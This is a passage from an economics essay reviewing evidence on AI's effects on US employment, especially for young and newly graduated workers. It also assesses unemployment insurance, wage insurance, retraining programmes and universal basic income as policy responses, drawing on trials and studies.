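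Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that they could have detected a rise of about 1 percentage point. The most exposed quarter is roughly 40 million people, so AI could have left a few hundred thousand of them unemployed without this method detecting it.

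The study did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation, although the result is only just statistically significant. Its main weakness is that it relies on data from one AI company's customers. Exposed workers also differ from unexposed workers in other ways, such as earning 47 percent more on average.

By contrast, Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing their jobs any faster.

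Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If 1,000 programmers lose their jobs each month and take four months to find another, about 4,000 are unemployed at any time. If the search takes six months, the number rises to about 6,000. This would fit the record-low benefit claims. It would also fit the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), which finds that the share of unemployed people who have been looking for at least six months is higher than before the pandemic in most age and education groups.

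Kaymak's finding does not show how much of the slowdown in hiring comes from AI. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) groups unemployed Americans by how steadily they usually work and how exposed their occupation is to AI. Between July 2023 and March 2026, the rate at which people left unemployment fell most for steady workers in exposed occupations. But this group is small and accounts for at most a third of the overall decline. Less exposed workers account for about half, so something besides AI's direct effect is also making jobs harder to find.

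Even the third may be too high. The two economists attribute the growing gap between exposed and other steady workers to AI, and note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. But the dot-com crash happened at the same time, so a slump in office work could produce the same pattern without new technology. Their exposure score also dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

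### New graduates

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, the effect should be easiest to see in summer, when students leave university and look for their first job. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) again used the Current Population Survey to examine June to August 2026. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that before December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting.

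Fairlie and Wu compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among the new graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including these people adds nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but Fairlie and Wu still find no significant increase in 2026.

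*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Tucker Smith also concluded, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, published by the Dallas Fed in September 2026, that AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

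These results can all be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's main measure would not show the loss. Averages can also hide a fall in employment among graduates of a few subjects. If a fifth of graduates had studied the most exposed subjects, a drop of 5 percentage points in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which is hard to detect in a household survey.

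Some young people may also have delayed looking for work. The Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen mainly because fewer moved straight from outside the workforce into a job. A student who stays on for a master's degree because no one is hiring does not count as unemployed.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers measure exposure to AI in different ways. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that people were using Claude for only 33 percent of them. Researchers may therefore classify different workers as exposed depending on whether they measure what AI can do or how people use it.

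The choice of exposure measure can change the result. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2025), a think tank, found that unemployment had risen by 0.30 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers, but by 0.94 points among the least exposed. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* repeated the analysis with several measures. Only two showed unemployment rising faster for exposed workers, by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and both used task ratings made by a GPT model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use one of these two for their charts, although they also find the gap for young workers with other measures.

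Age matters more, which may be why studies of the whole workforce find so little. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 of every 100 jobs in an occupation, and their employment falls by 19 percent while nobody else's changes, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.5 percent. In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier version of its analysis, described in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, found that the mix of occupations was changing at about the pace it did when computers and the internet spread. But if a firm stops hiring junior programmers and keeps its senior ones, the mix of occupations barely changes.

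Job advertisements show a similar split. The New York Fed found little sign that advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen because of AI, although hiring had slowed overall. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), looked at entry-level jobs separately. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged.

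The same report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. But growth might have slowed even without AI. Many firms hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Both changes would have reduced hiring in some of the same office jobs that AI affects.

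Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this. The gap for young workers kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already lost their extra gains from the pandemic, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. But the timing does not fit AI perfectly. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites other studies that find weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

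The evidence on pay is also mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between workers exposed to AI and other workers. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds that real wages grew more slowly where people used AI more, but finds no effect on employment. Salaries usually change slowly for people who keep their jobs, so payroll records may not show a loss that falls mainly on people who have to settle for a different job.

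I think AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations. Interest rates alone can't easily explain a gap that varies with age and type of AI use and keeps growing. But the 19 percent figure is closer to an upper estimate of AI's effect than to a best guess, because it shrinks after accounting for education and the national surveys show a smaller effect.

### Will firms wait for a recession?

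Goldman Sachs expects larger losses later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a forecast by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs, who assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. Briggs estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could be displaced along the way, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent. In August 2025, he and a colleague made the same productivity assumption but estimated displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent, so the estimate depends a great deal on choices other than that assumption.

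Briggs expected in June that nine percent, or about 15 million people, would be affected over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 people a month, adding about 8 percent to the 1.6 million layoffs employers already make each month. An economy that hires more than 5 million people a month could probably absorb them, although many would lose pay.

Briggs doubts that the losses would be spread evenly over time. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators do routine work that machines have been taking over for decades. The share of Americans in such jobs held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.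 At that rate, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 12,000 additional jobs if a recession raised unemployment by 3 points.

Goldman's economists suggest that firms use recessions to reorganise and to lay off their less productive workers. The writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg also cites, argues that AI will change employment slowly because managers like having people to supervise and someone to share the blame, and do not want to feel like villains. His argument is compatible with Goldman's, since these motives might stop managers from cutting jobs until falling sales gave them both a reason and an excuse.

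If a third of the 15 million lost their jobs in a single recession year, that would add more than 400,000 layoffs a month to those caused by the recession itself. Davis and von Wachter found that losing a job in a recession also tends to cost a worker about twice as much as losing one in good times.

The pattern comes from only four recessions, one of which was caused by a pandemic. Firms may also behave differently with AI, which needs less new equipment than a factory robot. Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027 and expects one more year of few hires and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect. If displacement rises sharply while the economy is still growing, Goldman's theory of timing is wrong.

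### Could these methods detect full automation?

Most of these studies look for AI's effect by comparing exposed workers with others. This works well while AI can do only some jobs. If AI displaced 10 percent of accountants and no nurses, the comparison would show a 10-point difference, but it would show none if AI displaced 10 percent of both. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it were the same for all workers. AGI with capable robots would affect nearly every occupation, so these comparisons would reveal less of AI's effect as it became better at everything.

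Even before that point, exposed workers could affect the workers researchers compare them with. If programmers who can't find work apply for jobs in shops and warehouses, pay there falls too. The gap between the two groups then narrows, even though the total harm has grown.

Economists would then have to rely on national totals, which would clearly show extreme job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. But good totals today are a weak guide to what AGI would do, because the labour market would look fairly healthy both in the fifth year of Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, long before wages collapse, and in a world where AI never got that far.

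The data are better suited to testing claims about the near future. They show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, but unemployment would have to more than double to reach even the bottom of his range. He may have softened his expectations, since Lichtenberg quotes him suggesting that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent.

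Two other measurements would be more informative about what happens as AI approaches AGI. One is how quickly the share of computing tasks that people give to Claude rises from 33 percent towards the 94 percent that language models could speed up, which would show whether firms adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity. The other is what happens to the young people whom employers no longer hire as programmers or analysts. If they find other work and their pay catches up, the economy is still creating jobs that people do better than machines. If they move from one occupation to the next and employers stop hiring in each, that would be the first real sign that Leontief's comparison of workers with horses had begun to apply.

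## Retraining, unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Someone who loses a job to AI while other employers are still hiring needs money during the search, may have to accept lower pay, and may need new skills to get hired. Governments have policies for each of these problems, and economists have tested some of those policies unusually well.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance usually pays laid-off American workers about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, though terms vary by state. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see two advantages in using this system for job losses from AI: it already exists, and officials don't have to work out why a job disappeared. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues that newer ideas such as UBI, a regular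 cash payment to everyone, would need new infrastructure and contentious decisions about who qualifies.

The cap on unemployment benefits hurts well-paid workers most, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI pay well. In a state that replaces half of lost wages up to $500 a week, someone who earned $800 a week gets $400, but a programmer who earned $2,000 gets $500, only a quarter of the lost wage.

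Unemployment insurance excludes many gig and informal workers, partly because it is hard to say when they are unemployed. *Solidarity Insurance*, from the research institute PERI at the University of Massachusetts, proposes extending benefits to more contractors, part-time workers and people looking for their first job. First-time jobseekers are especially important because the clearest change so far in occupations exposed to AI is that employers are hiring fewer beginners. Wage insurance would not help these jobseekers, because they have no former wage to insure.

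Six months may also be too short for someone whose whole occupation is shrinking. But research that Dynan and colleagues cite shows that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out, so longer benefits delay both. This delay does less harm when jobs are scarce. If ten people apply for every job, an applicant who tries harder mostly gets a job that one of the others would have taken. This is one reason economists find that benefits should be more generous at such times.

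Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, even if the job pays badly. Yet displaced workers often earn less for many years after they return to work.

### Wage insurance

When unemployment insurance ends because a worker has found a lower-paid job, wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay for a limited time. Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 a year takes a job that pays $40,000, and the scheme covers half the gap for two years. The worker receives an extra $10,000 a year, so their income is $50,000 for the first two years and $40,000 after that.

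Wage insurance encourages people to search harder for work, because any job that pays less than their old one brings in more than its wage. It also makes holding out for a better offer less worthwhile. With the insurance, a $40,000 job brings in $50,000 and a $46,000 job brings in $53,000, so $6,000 of extra pay is worth only $3,000 to the worker.

The United States ran a small scheme of this kind within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It covered only workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000, and it paid them half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. The worker in the example would have reached that limit after one year. A programmer whose pay fell from $140,000 to $70,000 would not have qualified.

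*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the scheme's effects. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them at 50 probably comes from the insurance. The study followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the study subtracted the same difference measured among workers whose TAA applications had failed.

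Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. This is a large gain compared with the $68,630 that workers just under the age limit earned on average.

It came from returning to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers did not end up in the worse-paid jobs that critics of wage insurance had feared, and they were no more likely to change industries, which supporters had hoped they would. The average recipient claimed about $5,600. Lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue more than covered the government's costs.

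These results are encouraging, but they come from people around 50, and the younger workers in the comparison could get extended unemployment benefits if they enrolled in training. This may have kept some of them out of work for longer, though Hyman and colleagues' simulations suggest that it does not explain the result. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

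The scheme was also tiny. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people newly claiming unemployment benefits were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants had the insurance. If most applicants had it, employers might offer lower wages, and people who hurried back to work might take jobs that others would have got.

Eligibility rules can also make a wage insurance scheme fail. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the gap between workers' old and new pay but required them to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. Over 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

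Some people will also think wage insurance is unfair. Two coworkers might each earn $40,000, but one would get another $10,000 from the government because of a higher previous salary. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a tax on workers could pay for the scheme, which would make it more like ordinary insurance.

### Training for particular industries

Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey favoured retraining over every other policy they were asked about. Yet government training programmes in the United States have a mixed record, as Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* They study sectoral programmes, which have done much better. The organisers find out which skilled jobs local employers are struggling to fill, train people for those jobs, and then help them get hired and stay employed.

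Four sets of randomised trials, with 6,465 participants in all, tested programmes of this kind. The organisers screened applicants and then gave places to some of the suitable ones by lottery. The table shows how much more the applicants who won a place earned than those who lost the lottery.

| Trial | Main fields | Gain in second year | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29% | No later measurement |
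| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, transport, manufacturing | 14% | 12% after six to seven years |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% in year five |
| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15% in year eleven |

Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs, because the effect on employment soon faded. Training can also raise earnings by much more than it costs. Per Scholas, a New York provider in WorkAdvance, spent about $4,500 more per person than people who lost the lottery received in similar services, and it raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years. But another WorkAdvance provider, St. Nick's Alliance, spent $7,500 per person and had little effect on earnings.

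The screening makes it hard to know how well such training would work for everyone. Applicants had to attend interviews, pass reading and mathematics tests and, in some programmes, pass a drug test. Most were people on low incomes without a degree, for whom a first skilled job was a big improvement. A laid-off accountant would more likely be trying to avoid ending up in a worse job than before.

Per Scholas and Year Up achieved some of the largest gains by preparing people for IT and office jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI. Their trials took place before language models could do much of this work, so the same courses might be less effective today.

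Trials like these also cannot show whether trainees took jobs from other people. An experiment in France, which Katz and colleagues describe, tested this by offering job-search help to different numbers of people in different places. Where unemployment was high, much of what participants gained came at the expense of other jobseekers. This should be less of a problem if employers are short of people with the skills being taught, but such shortages would be harder to find if AI were displacing workers in many fields at once.

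### Training for workers who lost jobs to trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a closer precedent for AI because it served people who had lost established careers. It paid for training and for up to three years of extended unemployment benefits while they studied.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) measured the program's effect on about 300,000 displaced workers by comparing cases handled by stricter and more lenient officials. Cases were assigned to officials almost at random, so workers with a lenient official were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

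Workers who took the benefits gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages, and most of the rest from more time in work. In places with high unemployment, they were also more likely to change industry or move away, which few workers hit by Chinese imports did on their own.

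But the advantage shrank, and by the tenth year both groups earned the same. These results also appear in the 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and most courses were vocational.

Two years of training and benefits under the programme cost about $50,000 a person, roughly as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, and considers this a lower bound. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found much smaller benefits. It covered people who had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished training during a severe recession.

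TAA's greatest weakness was its small reach. It helped about 200,000 workers a year in 2010 and 2011, about as many as American employers now lay off in four days. Some participants' benefits ran out before their courses ended, according to Fortune (2026). Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. They are right that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did little for most people who lost jobs to imports. But the best studies of its training and wage insurance find that the people who got help went on to work more.

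### Can people in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

The most direct evidence comes from the main federal training programme. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched participants in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only job-search help. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the comparison group. The most common of these workers were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025).

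People who trained for another job that was highly exposed to AI gained 29 percent less than those who aimed for other work. In a later version of the study, Hyman and colleagues report that the benefit of training for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations. This is good news as long as those occupations have room for more workers.

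But the estimates are probably too optimistic. They include only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it, so they leave out anyone who trained and then couldn't find work. Caseworkers decided who could train, and may have chosen people who were likely to do well anyway. The first version also found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers, and hiring is much slower now.

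Some workers will also find it harder to change jobs than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates occupations by how well placed their workers are to find other work. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are better placed than the typical American worker, and almost 11 million are not. Many of the workers likely to struggle most have clerical or administrative jobs.

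### Should only people displaced by AI get help?

Limiting help to people who lost their jobs to AI would save money and might win more political support. But someone would have to determine why each person lost their job. Suppose an insurance company that doesn't use AI loses customers to a cheaper rival that does, and lays off clerks. The clerks lost their jobs because of AI, but their employer can truthfully blame falling sales.

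Officials had the same difficulty with imports under TAA, and handled it badly. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that in its first six years the programme received 26 applications and approved none. Officials approved 81 percent of applications in 1980, but fewer than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after a new administration took a harder line. Hyman's method depended on different officials reaching different decisions about similar workers. These decisions would be even harder with AI, because customs officers record imports but nobody keeps comparable records of the work that firms hand over to software.

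One option is to ask employers why they cut jobs. OnLabor reports that New York now requires them to disclose when AI or automation has caused a mass layoff. But if the answer decided who got help, an employer might name AI as a favour to departing staff. If naming AI also led to a tax, the employer would have a reason not to mention it.

The Century Foundation proposes that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation. Officials could then check a worker's occupation, which is much easier than tracing the cause of a layoff. But the list would probably lag behind events. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

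Helping everyone who loses a job avoids these problems but costs more. If 5 million people a year claimed the $5,600 that the average TAA recipient got in wage insurance, the payments would cost $28 billion a year, before any savings on unemployment benefits. Even in the years after the 2007–2009 recession, TAA as a whole spent less than $1 billion a year. Helping everyone would also mean paying some people who could easily have found a good job without help.

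As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest looking for signs of lasting damage, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large fall in pay after the worker finds a new job. A fall in pay seems the best test, because it measures the harm itself and tax records already show it. It would treat the forty clerks the same whether they lost their jobs to AI, imports or bad management. But a fall in pay takes time to show up, so unemployment benefits would still have to come first, whatever the cause of the job loss.

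### How much time these policies buy

All three policies depend on other jobs being available. If AI takes over one occupation at a time while other employers keep hiring, these policies could get most displaced workers into new work. Dynan and colleagues discuss all three as responses to a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any time but new jobs continue to appear.

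Even then, they would not fully compensate people. The worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would lose $200,000 over ten years if it never recovered, and two years of wage insurance would replace $20,000 of that. A government that wanted to do more would have to pay for longer, at the risk of subsidising low-wage jobs indefinitely.

If AI displaced people in many occupations at once, these policies would mostly provide temporary help. Wage insurance does nothing for someone who has no job offer, and training works less well when employers have many applicants to choose from. Most of the support would have to come from longer unemployment benefits. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse and don't start growing again until about year 9. Twenty-six weeks of unemployment benefits followed by two years of wage insurance would run out in the third year.

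Faster progress in AI would also change which kinds of training are worth paying for. Project Quest's courses last one to three years, and it takes about nine years for the extra earnings to cover the cost. If AI could do the job within five years, the extra earnings would not cover it. Per Scholas trains people in 15 weeks, and its graduates' extra earnings could cover the cost within a year or two. Short courses are therefore safer when nobody knows how long a skill will stay useful, even though their benefits faded sooner in TAA.

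With AGI, workers might have to change jobs repeatedly, and benefits based on former pay would shrink each time. Suppose the worker who now earns $40,000 loses that job too and finds one that pays $20,000. Wage insurance would cover half of the new $20,000 gap, but only for two years, and the worker's income during that time would be $30,000 a year, half of the original $60,000.

Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, see wage insurance and retraining as policies for the near term, while there are still other jobs to move into. Similarly, Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, would insure people against lost income and help them into new work if AI raises unemployment only briefly. If AI leaves large numbers of people without work for good, she would guarantee them an income and worry less about whether the money discourages them from looking for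 a job, because making them search would mainly add applicants for each remaining job.

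## Paying everyone an income

A universal basic income (UBI) pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work, unlike unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which depend on what a person used to earn. How well it would address job losses from AI depends on what it costs, how people respond to it, and whether the payment keeps up with a fast-growing economy.

### UBI and its alternatives

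A negative income tax pays the full amount to people who earn nothing and less to those who earn more. Above a certain income, people pay tax instead. This looks much cheaper than a UBI, but it can leave each person with exactly as much money as a UBI would.

Suppose four people each receive a UBI of $12,000 and pay 30 percent tax on all their earnings. Under a negative income tax, each person would instead receive $12,000 minus 30 cents for every dollar they earn, so the payment would reach zero at $40,000. They would pay 30 percent tax only on earnings above that amount.

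| Earnings | UBI payment | Tax under the UBI | Negative income tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | Receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Neither pays nor receives | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | Pays $18,000 | $82,000 |

The government pays out $48,000 under the UBI and $18,000 under the negative income tax, and the tax covers the payments exactly in both cases. The extra $30,000 of UBI goes to people who pay it back in tax. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) explains that a UBI funded by suitably progressive income taxes makes only people with low market incomes better off on balance.

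The tax is also the only part of the policy that narrows the gap between rich and poor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the differences between incomes unchanged. In the example, the 30 percent tax shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest incomes from $100,000 to $70,000.

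A UBI and a negative income tax differ mainly in timing. People receive a UBI whatever they earn that month. Under a negative income tax, officials need to know each person's current income, so someone who has just lost a job may have to wait until the payment reflects the lost income.

Means-tested benefits also go to people on low incomes, but governments often withdraw them much faster as pay rises. Someone who loses 80 cents of benefits for each extra dollar of pay gains only $1,000 by earning $5,000 more, and may decide that the extra work is not worth it.

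Governments can also provide more services for free. Dynan and colleagues mention preschool, job training, public transport and care for older people, and think voters might support these more readily than means-tested benefits because everyone could use them. Health care would be especially important in the United States, where many people get their insurance through an employer. A basic income would leave little for other expenses if its recipients had to buy their own insurance.

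### What it would cost

Paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion a year, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest, and about a sixth of the US economy's annual output of just over $30 trillion.

This is the gross cost. The net cost is the amount transferred from people who pay in more than they receive to those who receive more than they pay in. In the example above, the gross cost of the UBI is $48,000 and the net cost is $18,000. The net cost is a better measure of what the better-off give up, but it leaves out the effect on incentives. Each person in the example loses 30 cents of every extra dollar earned, whichever scheme the government chooses.

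If AI replaced wages, the net cost would rise even if the gross cost stayed the same, because fewer people would be paying for their own UBI. The table shows what happens to the same four people if one of them owns the machines and receives all the income.

| Incomes before the UBI | Tax rate needed | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today: $0, $20,000, $40,000 and $100,000 | 30% | $18,000 |
| Same output, one owner: $0, $0, $0 and $160,000 | 30% | $36,000 |
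| Output doubles: $0, $0, $0 and $320,000 | 15% | $36,000 |
| Output grows tenfold: $0, $0, $0 and $1.6 million | 3% | $36,000 |

Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost about 17 percent of output today, 8 percent if output doubled, and less than 2 percent if it grew tenfold. The government would have to raise this money on top of existing taxes, and it would need to be able to tax what the machines earn.

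A government could save money by ending other benefits, but this would hurt some of the people who most need help. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Hoynes and Rothstein, who found that a UBI would send much more of the money to households with no children and no elderly or disabled members, and more to the middle class than to the poor. The average Social Security pension is over $22,500 a year, so replacing it with a $15,000 UBI would cut the average pensioner's benefit by more than a third. To avoid such losses, the government would have to keep the old benefits and pay for most of the UBI with new money.

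### What people did with the money

Many economists worry that people who receive money without working will work less. Studies of lottery winners and of negative income tax trials in the 1970s suggest that a 10 percent increase in unearned income reduces earnings by only about 1 percent. Several more recent programmes have paid larger sums or paid whole communities.

| Place | Recipients | Payment | Duration |
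|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
| Kenya | All adults in 44 villages with about 5,000 people | About $0.75 a day | 12 years |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month | 2 years |
| Alaska | Almost all residents, including children | Usually $1,000–$2,000 a year since 1996 | Since 1982 |

**Texas and Illinois.** The research organisation OpenResearch ran this study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. The payments raised recipients' household income by about 40 percent. In the latest version of the results, from January 2026, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 less a year. Their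 partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Altogether, households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar they received.

When the study first appeared in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues estimated a smaller fall in participation, of 2.0 percentage points.

Supporters of basic income often hope it will give people the security to wait for a better job, study or start a business. Recipients spent slightly longer between jobs, 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in new businesses or completed degrees, and recipients used most of their extra time for leisure. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third. The fall in work cost the government little in lost taxes. The main benefit was that people on low incomes could buy more and had more choice about how to spend their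 time.

Other American pilots seem more encouraging. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published job results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and small trials can easily show a gain or loss by chance.

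The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, goes further in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), concluding that cash strengthens employment. The paper reports that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60 percent of programmes. But it combines randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts, and many people would have found work anyway as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The OpenResearch study is better evidence because it was large, lasted three years and checked people's answers against official earnings records.

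The charity GiveDirectly funds the Kenyan trial, which covers 295 villages. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, adults in 80 of them received the same payments for only two years, and 100 villages received nothing. In the remaining villages, each household got a lump sum worth about two years of payments.

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after nearly two years, people in the villages with the long-term payments were doing as much work as people in the comparison villages. They did less farm work for wages and spent more time running their own businesses, most of them shops. There were 25 percent more businesses outside farming, and total revenue after costs across all the villages' businesses rose by more than half. People ate better and were less depressed.

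The lump sums helped businesses about as much as the long-term payments, but did less for people's mental health. The two-year payments helped businesses less, even though all three groups had received about the same amount of money by then. The promise of ten more years of income may have made people more willing to invest. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost their extra business income when Covid-19 arrived, but still suffered less from hunger, sickness and depression than people in the comparison villages.

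These gains came in places where many people could have used a little capital but had no way to borrow it. They are weak evidence of what payments would do for a laid-off office worker in a rich country, who needs an employer more than money to stock a business.

The Finnish trial replaced unemployment benefits with an equal payment that people kept if they found a job. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues describe in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* how officials chose the recipients at random and made participation compulsory, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. The comparison group was about 173,000 other unemployed people.

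Recipients did not work more than the comparison group in the first year. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but the government had tightened the rules for everyone else on unemployment benefits, so the basic income may not have caused the difference. One analysis found that recipients bought 8 to 11 percent fewer psychiatric drugs, which suggests better mental health. After the trial ended, the differences between the two groups mostly disappeared.

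People who stayed unemployed received no more money than before, so the trial mainly tested the effect of removing the conditions on benefits. Recipients did not have to look for work, and they did not work less as a result. This is reassuring for a country that already supports unemployed people, but it does not show what a large additional payment would do.

Alaska invests some of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from the returns. Almost everyone gets it, so *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. The study found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time.

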